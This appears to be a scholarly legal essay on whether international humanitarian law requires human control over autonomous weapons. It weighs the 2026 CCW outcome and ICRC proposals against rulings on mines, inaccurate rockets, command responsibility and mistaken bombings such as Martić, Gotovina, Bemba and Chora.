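The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the group's report. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a report in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, compares the main proposals with the outcome.

| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
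| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text under which the group would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone, and the parties finally told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

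According to 日本時事新聞, the final document gives the group until 2028 to specify which principles and requirements of IHL apply to these weapons and how states should implement them. The group must also consider whether IHL needs codifying and developing, and must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. This goes beyond the 2023 mandate, which required only elements. But the wording is weak evidence that a binding rule will follow, because the parties told the group in 2021 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and no binding rule resulted.

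The conference also endorsed the elements from the September report, but it did not give them the force of law. Jurist reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The headline of the coalition's announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, omits the second group. A state that is open to negotiations may not have decided what the law should be, let alone what it already requires.

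### Whether calls for a treaty show a gap in the law

Opponents of the independent-duty view can argue that nearly a hundred states would not be seeking or considering a treaty on human control if IHL already required it. Some supporters of a treaty seem to concede that IHL does not. According to Jurist, a majority at the conference held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

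States also write treaties to clarify rules they already have, and the ICRC gives this reason for wanting one. Varella reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (2026) that in March the ICRC asked for a text that would clarify how existing rules apply and add further measures. The ICRC accepts that states disagree about what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons. Because of that disagreement, someone who believes a launch is already unlawful might still want a treaty that explicitly forbids it.

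Its answer works for some of its proposals and not for others. In its August 2026 paper the ICRC presents the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as a statement of existing law. It recommends two additions as well:

- a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people; and
- a restriction of other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

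The ICRC wants the instrument to do more than restate the law, so it proposes prohibitions and restrictions that it describes as "additional and complementary to existing IHL". It finds realistic combat hard to imagine in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of striking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. To support the second addition, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Both additions would reduce risks that the current rules address only case by case.

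Each clause of the proposed new rules therefore has to be examined separately. The proposed ban on weapons aimed at people is some evidence that no such general ban exists, because its leading advocate presents it as an addition to existing law. Article 51(4) already covers weapons with uncontrollable effects, so the proposal to ban them is not evidence of a gap. The clause on human judgement and control is harder to classify. The ICRC calls it essential and values its measures as practical guidance, but in its August paper it links only the clause on effects, not this one, to a particular existing rule.

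### Whether wide support shows that the duty exists

Supporters of the independent-duty view can point to a long record of agreement, from the consensus report of 2019 to the elements of 2026. On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions, a draft resolution urging the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. If nearly every government says that people must control these weapons, this might look like the belief in a legal obligation that customary law requires.

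Most of these statements do not address whether giving up control of a weapon is itself a violation of existing law. States that vote to begin negotiations are expressing a wish about future law. In resolution 80/57 the UN General Assembly did address existing law, reaffirming that any weapon that "cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law must not be used". But a supporter of the compliance view would readily accept that sentence, because it makes compliance the test and does not mention control.

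Before the group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate stated that accepting the text did not acknowledge that its formulations reflected "settled rules of customary international law". She added that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct human control. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it had particular reason to keep the Protocol's duties from binding it through custom. One state's objection cannot stop a customary rule from forming, but a state that objects persistently while the rule is forming may avoid being bound by it. Türkiye's statement shows that a state could join the consensus in September and still deny that any duty of control existed.

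The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that General Assembly resolutions fell short of establishing *opinio juris* when substantial numbers of states had voted against them or abstained. Far fewer states, fourteen in all, opposed the October resolution or abstained, but they include several of those with the most at stake. State practice also weighs against the duty, because states have long used mines and missiles that nobody can recall, and have generally regulated how these weapons behave without requiring a person to approve each strike.

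A protest by one state against another would be better evidence. Suppose a state launched a munition that nobody could stop, and it fell harmlessly in a desert. If the enemy government condemned the launch as a breach of IHL solely because nobody could stop the munition, and other states agreed, they would be applying the independent duty as law. Condemning a munition that struck a market would be much weaker evidence, since the ordinary rules would explain the complaint.

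Russia, the United States and the states seeking a treaty all accept that human judgement or control has a part in complying with IHL. A party would find it hard to defend launching a weapon to any of them if nobody had considered its target profile, the area or the likely presence of civilians, even if the weapon hit nothing. The party would also have failed to take feasible precautions, so a court could find a breach without deciding whether a separate duty of control exists.

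## Court rulings on weapons that could not be aimed or were left unattended

International courts have ruled on unattended sea mines that exploded, and on rockets and bombs too inaccurate for the places where they fell. These rulings apply to autonomous weapons only by analogy, and they come from different kinds of court. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) settles disputes between states, criminal tribunals try individuals, and human rights courts decide whether a state has breached a human rights treaty. But in each case the judges had to say exactly what the responsible party did wrong, so their reasons can show whether the loss of control mattered to them.

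### A minefield that nobody announced

On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing the damaged ship. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut loose 22 moored contact mines in a channel that the navy had checked and found clear in early 1945.

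In the ICJ's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the court could not establish who had laid the mines. Britain blamed two Yugoslav warships acting with Albania's connivance, but the court found that the evidence was not conclusive enough for such a serious charge. It held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield. Albanian lookouts closely watched the strait, and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore. The court's naval experts sent a blacked-out motor ship past one of the lookout posts on a moonless night, and observers there clearly saw and heard it.

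Albania's knowledge of the mines gave it a duty to notify shipping in general and to warn the approaching warships. A lookout post reported the ships at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody warned them. The court based the duty on "elementary considerations of humanity", the freedom of maritime communication, and each state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states. It expressly declined to rely on the 1907 Hague convention on contact mines because it applies in wartime.

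Albania's wrong was therefore its failure to warn ships about the mines. Nobody proved that Albania had ever controlled the mines, so the court could not have held it responsible for giving up control of them. When the court discussed control, it meant Albania's control over its territory. That control did not by itself prove that Albania knew of the mines, but it allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

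In 1986 the ICJ dealt with a state that had laid the mines itself. The extracts in the ICRC's *ICJ, Nicaragua v. United States* show that the court found that the US president had authorised a government agency to mine Nicaraguan ports, and that the mines were in place in early 1984. The ICJ's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* records that the court had to give effect to an American reservation excluding certain disputes under multilateral treaties from its jurisdiction. The court therefore could not apply the 1907 convention directly and decided the point under customary law.

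The ICJ reasoned that a state that mines waters open to foreign ships without warning breaches the humanitarian principles underlying the 1907 convention, which requires notice even in wartime. It held, by fourteen votes to one, that the United States had broken customary law "by failing to make known the existence and location of the mines". It held separately that laying mines in Nicaraguan waters violated Nicaragua's sovereignty and the ban on the use of force. The mining would have violated both even if the United States had been able to switch off every mine by radio.

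Under the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, a navy that lays mines without telling anyone where they are breaches the duty to give notice, even if it keeps control of them and can disarm them remotely at any moment. A navy that cannot disarm its mines meets the duty if it publishes their exact position.

Letts nevertheless lists keeping some control over deployed mines among the principles he believes the ICJ has reinforced or affirmed. He cites *Corfu Channel*, *Nicaragua* and a 2003 judgment about attacks on Iranian oil platforms. The court's findings against Albania and the United States support the principle of notification on his list, but they do not establish a duty to keep control.

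Neither ruling applies easily to a loitering munition over a battlefield. The court was protecting peaceful ships that had a right to pass. A minefield can still keep the enemy out after its location is published, but announcing a loitering munition's flight path might defeat the purpose of launching it. The attacker's duty to warn civilians allows for this because it applies only where circumstances permit.

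### The opinion on nuclear weapons

The ICJ came closer to the problem of uncontrollable effects in its 1996 advisory opinion, which answered the UN General Assembly's question of whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court accepted that the destructive power of these weapons cannot be contained in space or time. It also restated the basic IHL principle that states must never make civilians the object of attack and consequently must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets.

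Despite these premises, the court concluded only that the use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to IHL, and that it could not say definitively whether this was so in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote decided it. Britain had argued that a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas, or troops in a sparsely populated area, might cause few civilian casualties. The court did not endorse this argument, but said that it lacked the information to conclude that every use would necessarily break the law.

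This opinion counts against the independent-duty view. If giving up control of a weapon's effects were unlawful in itself, nuclear weapons would be among the clearest examples, and the court would not have needed to consider where or against whom a state might use them. The court also derived the ban on indiscriminate weapons from the protection of civilians, as the word "consequently" shows. But the opinion is advisory and left the hardest case undecided, so it does not show that any particular uncontrollable weapon is lawful.

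### The rockets fired at Zagreb

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had to decide whether the rockets fired at Zagreb, the Croatian capital, in May 1995 were capable of hitting their targets. Croatia had launched an offensive on 1 May against the Republic of Serbian Krajina, a breakaway Serb territory. Its president, Milan Martić, responded by ordering the rocket attacks, which took place on 2 and 3 May. The rockets killed seven people and injured at least 214. They struck shopping streets, a school and the national theatre, and a police officer died outside a children's hospital while trying to defuse an unexploded bomblet.

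The weapon was the M-87 Orkan, a launcher for unguided rockets. Each rocket carried 288 bomblets, and each bomblet held 420 steel pellets with a lethal range of ten metres. That makes about 120,000 pellets per rocket, the figure in the ICTY's *Summary of Judgement for Milan Martić* (2007). The crews fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away, although the weapon's maximum range was 50 kilometres. In the full judgment, the ICTY's *Prosecutor v Milan Martić* (2007), the trial judges accepted an expert's evidence that at 49 kilometres a rocket could miss by about a kilometre in any direction. The expert described an ellipse extending 972 metres from its centre one way and 1,032 metres the other, so its area was

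π × 972 × 1,032 ≈ 3.15 million square metres, or about 315 hectares.

A crew aiming at a military headquarters in Zagreb was in effect aiming at an area of more than three square kilometres. The bomblets from one rocket covered about two hectares, less than 1 per cent of that area.

Martić's lawyers argued that the city contained military targets, including the defence ministry, the presidential palace and the airport. His army had reported firing at all three. Of these, the rockets hit only the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park. The judges considered the presence of military targets irrelevant because the Orkan, given its characteristics and the firing range "in this specific instance", could not hit specific targets. They called it an indiscriminate weapon and inferred from its use that Martić had wilfully made the civilian population the object of attack.

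That inference also required knowledge of the weapon's effects. The judges found that those involved knew before the first attack what effects firing the Orkan at Zagreb would have, and that after news coverage there could be no doubt about them before the second. The same reasoning could apply to a commander who watches one munition dive into a civilian lorry and then launches another with the same target profile over the same road.

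On appeal, the ICTY (2008) upheld the finding but tied it to "the circumstances of the case". Martić had relied on reports that gave a typical error ellipse of 180 by 165 metres. The appeal judges replied that the reports did not explain how these figures were calculated, and that dispersion depends on range. They added that even an error of this size would hardly make the trial judges' finding unreasonable.

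This last remark is harder to accept. A trial witness put the defence ministry complex at 300 by 400 metres, so with the smaller error, many rockets aimed at its centre would have landed on or close to it. It would therefore be an exaggeration to call the rockets incapable of hitting that target, though firing them might still have been unlawful because of the spread of the bomblets and the number of civilians nearby. The claim that they could not hit it is much stronger with the larger error, which the trial judges had accepted.

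The appeal judges also refused to compare the Orkan with the more powerful Luna rocket, which Martić's forces had too. They thought the availability of another weapon was irrelevant to whether the Orkan was indiscriminate. On that approach, a force with only Orkans would have had no better excuse for firing them at Zagreb.

*Martić* supports the breach-at-launch view more directly than the other rulings. The facts that made the rockets indiscriminate, namely their range, their expected error and the density of the city, were all settled before firing. The case offers little support for the independent-duty view. People chose the target and the moment of every launch, so nobody had handed the decision to a machine. Nobody could recall the rockets once they were fired, but the judges did not treat that as what made the attacks unlawful. The Orkan's main military use is against soldiers and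 armoured vehicles, and nothing in the judges' reasoning would forbid firing it at a tank brigade on an empty plain.

### The 200-metre standard

In August 1995, Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina shelled Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac, four towns in the same breakaway territory. The trial judges measured how far the shells landed from targets the Croatian army could have considered military. They treated a shell that fell within 200 metres of such a target as evidence of a lawful attack, and one that fell farther away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. In 2011 they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and his co-accused, Mladen Markač, to 18, according to the International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač*.

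The ICTY (2012) found on appeal that no trial evidence suggested a 200-metre margin of error. Three witnesses discussed accuracy, but their evidence did not lead to one figure.

| Witness | Weapon and distance | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Konings, a Dutch artillery expert | 155 mm gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 m in range from internal factors, plus 18–60 m for each external factor, such as wind |
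| Rajčić, a Croatian artillery chief | 130 mm gun at 26 km | About 70–75 m in distance and 15 m along the axis |
| Leslie, a senior UN officer in Knin | 130 mm guns and rocket launchers | A first shot within 400 m was acceptable |

The expected miss distance depends heavily on how Konings's figures are combined. He named four external factors: muzzle velocity, wind speed, air temperature and air density. If each moved a shell 60 metres in the same direction as an internal error of 55 metres, the total miss would be 295 metres. If the errors were independent, the usual method would give about 132 metres (the square root of 55² + 4 × 60²). The trial judges used a margin of 200 metres, which lies between these results, but they showed no such calculation. They also applied the margin to all four towns, although the firing distances they had found differed by up to eight kilometres and some of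 the weapons were rocket launchers, which are less accurate than guns.

According to the ICTY transcript of the ruling, all five appeal judges agreed that the trial judges had derived the standard wrongly, but they disagreed about what followed from that. Three held that without an established margin of error they could not exclude the possibility that every shell had been aimed at a legitimate target. They also thought that some shells in Knin might have been aimed at moving military vehicles. The tribunal acquitted both men. SENSE, a news agency that covered the trials, reports that Judge Carmel Agius objected in his dissent that at least 50 projectiles had landed 300 to 700 metres from the nearest military target. He also pointed out that Gotovina's artillery commander had put the margin of error below 200 metres.

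In a footnote, the *Gotovina* appeal judges said they took no position on whether weapons with specific ranges of error would be lawful in particular contexts, so the acquittals do not mean that an attacker may lawfully miss by 200 or 400 metres. *Martić* and *Gotovina* differ mainly in the evidence. In *Martić*, the figure of about a kilometre for the Orkan's error came from firing tables and an expert who explained his calculation, while the 200-metre margin in *Gotovina* had no identifiable source.

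For autonomous weapons, *Gotovina* suggests that a prosecutor would need performance figures for the weapon as the force used it. A false-match rate measured on a sunny test range in summer would be weak evidence of how the weapon performs on a snow-covered road in January. Missing figures help the accused in a criminal trial, because the prosecution has to prove guilt. Under the ICRC's blind-firing argument, however, not knowing how a weapon will behave counts against launching it. A commander who launched an untested munition could therefore avoid conviction for lack of evidence even though the state had breached the law on attacks.

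### Inaccurate weapons near civilians

Two human rights courts have examined a state's decision to use a powerful, inaccurate weapon near its own population. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights considered the bombing of Katyr-Yurt, a Chechen village that separatist fighters had entered in February 2000. Russian aircraft dropped heavy unguided bombs with a damage radius of more than a kilometre. Zara Isayeva's son and three nieces died as the family tried to leave.

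The court accepted that the aim of acting against the fighters was legitimate, but found that Russia had not planned and carried out the operation with the necessary care for civilian lives. It considered the use of such bombs in a populated area, outside wartime and without first evacuating civilians, incompatible with the caution expected of a law-enforcement body. Russia had declared neither martial law nor a state of emergency in Chechnya, so the court applied the ordinary standards of the European Convention on Human Rights. These restrict killing more than IHL does, so the ruling does not prove that the same bombing would have breached IHL.

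In *Santo Domingo Massacre v. Colombia* (2012), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights relied more openly on IHL. During fighting with guerrillas in December 1998, the crew of a Colombian air force helicopter dropped a cluster device on the village of Santo Domingo, killing 17 people and injuring 27. The court rejected Colombia's claim that a guerrilla truck bomb had caused the explosion. It held that, because of the device's lethality and limited precision, dropping it in or near the village was contrary to the principle of precautions. The court can find violations only of human rights treaties within its jurisdiction, but it used IHL to interpret the right to life in the American Convention on Human Rights.

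*Santo Domingo* is the more useful precedent for a launch in war, because the court used a rule that also binds attackers under IHL. The court's reasoning depended on where the crew released the weapon. The same device would have been just as inaccurate if dropped on a guerrilla camp deep in the forest, but it would have endangered few civilians.

### Breaches without harm and the place of control

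In every case where a court ruled on an actual use of weapons, people had died or been injured. The courts therefore did not have to decide whether a dangerous launch that hurt nobody was a breach, although some of their reasoning is relevant to that question.

In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ found a breach that had caused no damage. After the explosions, the British navy swept the mines from Albanian waters against Albania's wishes. Albania's counsel claimed no money, since the sweeping had caused no damage, and asked only for a declaration. The ICJ held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty and treated its own declaration to that effect as sufficient satisfaction. However, the duty Britain had broken was to respect another state's territory, which has nothing to do with how a weapon behaves.

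The order in *Nicaragua* comes closer to recognizing that using a weapon can be a breach even if no one is harmed. It treats the failure to make the mines known as the breach and does not mention an explosion as a condition. Read literally, it would cover a secret minefield that no ship ever entered. But the mines had caused injuries and damage, so the court did not have to decide such a case. *Isayeva* offers a different kind of support, because the court found a breach of Isayeva's own right to life even though she survived. However, the bombs had put her in mortal danger and killed her relatives.

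In *Martić*, the ICTY required death or serious injury among civilians for the crime of attacking them, so Martić could not have been convicted of that crime if every rocket had fallen into an empty park. This seems to suggest that giving up control of a weapon is not itself a violation. But the requirement is part of the definition of a crime for which individuals can be imprisoned. Article 51(4) does not require any such harm, and the rockets would have been just as incapable of hitting their targets if they had injured no one.

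The rulings also show what might have spared each party the finding against it.

| Ruling | What the court found wrong | What might have avoided the finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Corfu Channel* | Albania did not warn ships about mines it knew of | A timely warning |
| *Nicaragua*, on notice | The United States did not disclose the mines it had laid | Publishing their existence and location |
| *Martić* | Martić ordered widely scattering rockets fired into a city | A weapon able to hit the military targets |
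| *Isayeva* | Russia used heavy bombs in a village without enough care | Evacuation, or a less destructive weapon |
| *Santo Domingo* | Colombia used an imprecise cluster device in or near a village | Keeping the device away from the village |

These remedies do not include the power to stop or recall the weapon. That power could have saved lives in some of the cases. For example, someone able to disarm the Corfu mines by radio could have let the *Saumarez* pass safely. But the judges asked what the party knew, whom it had warned, how accurate the weapon was and how many civilians were nearby. On that approach, someone challenging the launch of a loitering munition would have a stronger case if they showed its false-match rate and how much traffic was on the road below than if they proved it had no radio link.

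## Court rulings on commanders who failed to control or verify

Courts have convicted commanders for failing to control their soldiers. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a leader is responsible for war crimes that subordinates commit if the leader should have prevented or punished them, even if the leader did not order them. This is the closest thing in existing law to a duty to keep control, because the prosecutor's case is based on the leader's failure to control subordinates. It is less clear how far the doctrine helps in judging a weapon, since it concerns crimes by soldiers and a munition cannot commit a crime.

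### A general charged with failing to control his army

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines on 9 October 1944, shortly before American forces invaded. Over the following months, his troops murdered, tortured and raped civilians and prisoners. American prosecutors listed 123 allegations. The first was a plan to exterminate much of the population of Batangas province, where they said more than 25,000 civilians were victims. A military commission of five officers heard 286 witnesses and, on 7 December 1945, sentenced Yamashita to hang.

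The prosecutors charged that Yamashita had "failed to discharge his duty as commander to control" his troops, "permitting them to commit" atrocities. They did not allege that he had committed or ordered any of these crimes. In *In re Yamashita* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to two that the charge described a violation of the law of war. The majority concluded that a commander must take the appropriate measures within his power to control his troops. It found this duty in provisions such as the 1907 Hague rule that an armed force must have a commander responsible for his subordinates. It reasoned that the law could hardly protect civilians and prisoners if commanders were free to neglect reasonable measures. The Court did not review the evidence, which it left to the military authorities.

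Justice Frank Murphy dissented, pointing out that nobody had accused Yamashita of even knowing about the crimes. He found no precedent for such a charge. American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his troops, and then tried him for failing to control them, which Murphy called "the crime of inefficiency in controlling your troops". He accepted that the case would have been entirely different if Yamashita had known of the atrocities. Justice Wiley Rutledge agreed with Murphy about the charge, but objected mainly to the unfairness of the trial, in which the commission had admitted hearsay and given the defence little time to prepare. The Americans hanged Yamashita on 23 February 1946.

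The majority treated control of troops as a legal duty, whereas the courts that ruled on mines and rockets did not treat control of weapons as one. But the duty's purpose was to prevent violations, and the majority spoke of personal responsibility "when violations result". On this reasoning, Yamashita would have committed no crime if his soldiers had behaved well despite a complete breakdown of command. Murphy's objection also applies less to a commander who launches a munition without a radio link, because that commander chose to do without control, while Yamashita's defence was that the enemy had broken his control over his army.

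### Article 28 and the Bemba appeal

Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), puts the doctrine in writing. A commander who has effective control of his troops is responsible for those of their crimes that result from his "failure to exercise control properly over such forces" (quoted in Steiner, 2016, *Separate Opinion of Judge Sylvia Steiner*). He is responsible only if he knew of the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or to refer them for prosecution.

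Steiner was one of the judges who tried Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician. His armed movement, the MLC, sent troops to the Central African Republic in October 2002, where they murdered, raped and pillaged over four and a half months. The trial judges convicted Bemba in March 2016 and later sentenced him to 18 years. According to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), the appeal judges reversed the conviction by three votes to two. They first excluded crimes that the charges had not properly covered, which left one murder, the rapes of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. They then identified seven errors in the finding that Bemba had not done enough. For example, the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was for him to investigate in a foreign country, and had blamed him for the poor results of inquiries he had ordered. The two dissenters thought the majority had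 accepted Bemba's arguments uncritically. They would have upheld the conviction because, in their view, his measures fell far short of what his extensive powers allowed.

In the appeal judgment, the ICC majority limited what Article 28 requires of commanders. It held that the article is "not a form of strict liability" and does not oblige commanders to do things they have no power to do or to take every conceivable measure. They may consider the effect on their operations and choose the least disruptive measure that can reasonably be expected to work. The trial judges must also identify the specific step that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken. By that standard, a prosecutor in a loitering munition case would have to show, for instance, that a recallable version was available and would have prevented the strike, rather than just say that the user "should have kept control".

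The appeal left open whether the failure of control must have caused the crimes. *Leila Sadat on Bemba Gombo reversal* (2018) reports that the two dissenters agreed with Steiner that it must, while two judges in the majority disagreed. The fifth judge, Chile Eboe-Osuji, argued in a separate opinion published by the ICC (2018) that a failure to act can be a cause when the person had a specific legal duty to act. One of his examples was an English case in which the court convicted a railway gatekeeper of manslaughter after he left a crossing gate open and a train hit a cart, killing a man.

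If causation is necessary, the law punishes a commander for contributing to the crimes through poor control. Without that requirement, the offence is closer to the breach of duty itself, which would fit the independent-duty view better. Even then, Article 28 applies only where subordinates have committed crimes, so it does not punish a loss of control that leads to no crime.

### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

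Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that machines cannot bear criminal responsibility under current law. A munition that dives into an ambulance has no guilty mind, so it has committed no war crime that its commander could have failed to prevent or punish under Article 28. Command responsibility does apply if a soldier deliberately sends the munition after the ambulance and a superior who should have known does nothing, because the soldier is then a subordinate who has committed a crime.

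The requirement of effective control makes the analogy even harder to draw. Article 28 applies to forces that the commander is able to control, and the *Bemba* majority measured the commander's duty by what he could do. Nobody can control a munition without a link once it is in the air, so the doctrine, applied literally, would excuse the munition's user from the moment of launch. As with the duty to cancel an attack, any fault would have to lie in the decision to launch, which the rules on attacks already cover.

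Peter Margulies, a law professor at Roger Williams University, argued in 2017 that command responsibility should be extended to autonomous weapons. Commanders would have to review and adjust the weapons' behaviour frequently, a standard he called "dynamic diligence". Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic had argued in a 2015 report that the doctrine does not fit because a robot cannot commit a crime in the legal sense, and that a commander might be unable to foresee or prevent what it did.

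The case for extending command responsibility to weapons draws on an imbalance in the Rome Statute. A commander who did not know, but should have known, that an unruly platoon was about to murder villagers can be guilty under Article 28. If the same commander carelessly launches a munition that kills the same villagers, Article 28 does not apply, and the prosecutor generally has to prove intent. Eboe-Osuji's opinion makes the imbalance harder to justify, because he based the commander's duty on an "endangerment rationale". If the duty exists because of the danger, it is not obvious why the danger has to come from people.

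There is still a good reason for the difference. When a platoon murders villagers, the law holds the commander responsible for carelessness about a crime that others committed, but when a munition hits the wrong target, the commander's carelessness is the only wrongdoing. Treating that carelessness as a war crime would create a new offence of negligent killing in combat, which courts should leave to the states that write the treaties.

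### Two bombing runs on the wrong place

Criminal courts require proof of an individual's guilt. Other tribunals have ruled on whether a state checked carefully enough before and during an attack, which is closer to the question raised by an unsupervised weapon.

On 5 June 1998, during the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, Eritrea sent four aircraft at intervals to attack the airport at Mekele, an Ethiopian town. The first had no bombs and strafed the airport. The second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway. The third and fourth dropped theirs on the neighbourhood around the Ayder School, about seven kilometres from the airport. Ethiopia counted 53 civilians killed, including 12 schoolchildren, and 185 wounded.

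In its *Partial Award* of April 2004, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission did not accept that Eritrea had aimed at the neighbourhood. Eritrea had every reason to use its few aircraft against the enemy air force, and no reason to start a practice of bombing civilians when Ethiopia appeared stronger in the air. The commission could not establish what had gone wrong. Inexperienced staff might have loaded the same wrong data into both aiming computers, or the fourth pilot might have aimed at the smoke from the third pilot's bombs.

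The commission nevertheless held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, the standard in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. It objected to how Eritrea had carried out the attack, but not to the target or the cluster bombs. Nor did it object to the inexperienced crews, since Eritrea had few others. Two of the three bombing runs had missed badly, which the commission took as a sign that essential care was lacking. Afterwards, the deputy commander of the air force questioned only the third pilot, who was on his first mission and said he had hit his target. Nobody inspected the computers, and the commission saw no evidence of changes in training. Eritrea also refused to name the pilots. The commission cited *Corfu Channel* and drew adverse inferences from Eritrea's failure to produce evidence that only Eritrea could obtain.

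The inference from the misses is reasonable if the two errors were independent. For illustration, suppose that a careful crew had a 5 per cent chance of missing by that much. The chance of two or more such misses in three runs would then be

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

If both aircraft carried the same wrong data, however, the two misses came from a single error. Similarly, one fault in a program shared by autonomous munitions could cause a hundred wrong strikes, so the number of wrong strikes would be weak evidence of how careful the force had been. Whether anyone examined the first wrong strike before launching the next munition would be better evidence.

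Eritrea's liability did not depend on giving up control. A pilot flew each aircraft and could decide when to release the bombs without relying on the computer. In the same award, the commission considered anti-personnel mines, which nobody controlled once they were laid. Eritrea had used them extensively in one district, mostly around its trenches, and no mine treaty was in force between the two states. The commission found no pattern of unlawful use. To hold Eritrea liable, it would have needed to find that Eritrea used the mines indiscriminately or to target civilians, and it said that mining the approaches to trenches would in principle be lawful under customary law. These findings are hard to reconcile with a customary duty to keep control of every weapon.

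### The bombing at Chora

In June 2007 Taliban fighters attacked Dutch and Afghan government forces in the Chora valley in Afghanistan. In the early hours of 17 June, after the fighting had eased, Dutch-led forces bombed a walled family compound that they had numbered quala 4131. Airwars' *The Bombing of Quala 4131* (2024) reports at least 11 civilians killed there, while *No appeal against judgment concerning bombing of Chora June 2007*, from the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, reports at least 15.

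Survivors and relatives sued the Netherlands, and the Hague District Court ruled for them on 23 November 2022. The Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (2022) calls the case unusual because the court decided it under Dutch tort law, although the outcome depended on IHL. Bamnios's *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)* reproduces the main parts of the judgment in English.

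The court asked whether a reasonable commander could have ordered the attack on the information available at the time. It made allowance for the danger and the pressure on the Dutch troops. But the state had only two facts about the enemy's presence. A map from about 20 hours before the bombing showed enemy units in the area, and Dutch troops had come under fire from roughly that direction about 15 hours before the bombing. The Taliban had been advancing past the compound towards a base in the valley, so fighters who were nearby in the morning might have moved on by night. The Netherlands conceded that these facts were not enough without more recent information.

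The Dutch state's lawyers argued that more recent intelligence had plausibly existed and that nobody had recorded everything. The court found this too vague. Because Dutch forces had bombed a home deliberately, some hours after the battle had subsided, the state had to explain as precisely as possible why the commander had considered the home a military objective. The state could not do so, so the court assumed that the commander had lacked sufficient grounds and held that the bombing breached the principle of distinction. According to Airwars, the defence ministry said that vital evidence must have been lost or destroyed, and the victims' lawyers replied that it had probably never existed. The government announced on 3 February 2023 that it would not appeal and would pay damages, as reported in Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims of 2007 Afghanistan*.

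Dutch personnel controlled these bombs in every sense that matters for autonomous weapons. People chose the compound, a controller on the ground confirmed that the pilot was aiming at the right one, and the guided bombs hit it. The state lost because it could not show what its commander knew. *Chora* therefore shows that human control is not enough to make an attack lawful, though it leaves open whether control is necessary.

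The ruling creates a problem for a force that uses weapons which find their own targets. If a munition strikes a house, nobody may be able to explain why that house looked like a target. The force could produce the target profile, the test results and the commander's study of the area, and its position would be stronger if the munition had transmitted its sensor data before impact. Bo and colleagues suggest that digital logs could make some investigations easier, although opaque software may make others harder. Under the approach in *Mekele* and *Chora*, a state that keeps no such records takes a legal risk. Both decisions are persuasive rather than binding for other courts, and the Dutch court applied its own rules on who must explain what.

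### When giving up control is also a crime

Every war crime in an attack is also a breach of IHL, but most breaches are not war crimes. Bo and colleagues point out that the definitions of war crimes do not cover failing to take precautions. A court may use such a failure as evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians, but it cannot convict for the failure alone. A conviction for an unlawful attack also requires a particular state of mind, which differs between the two main treaties.

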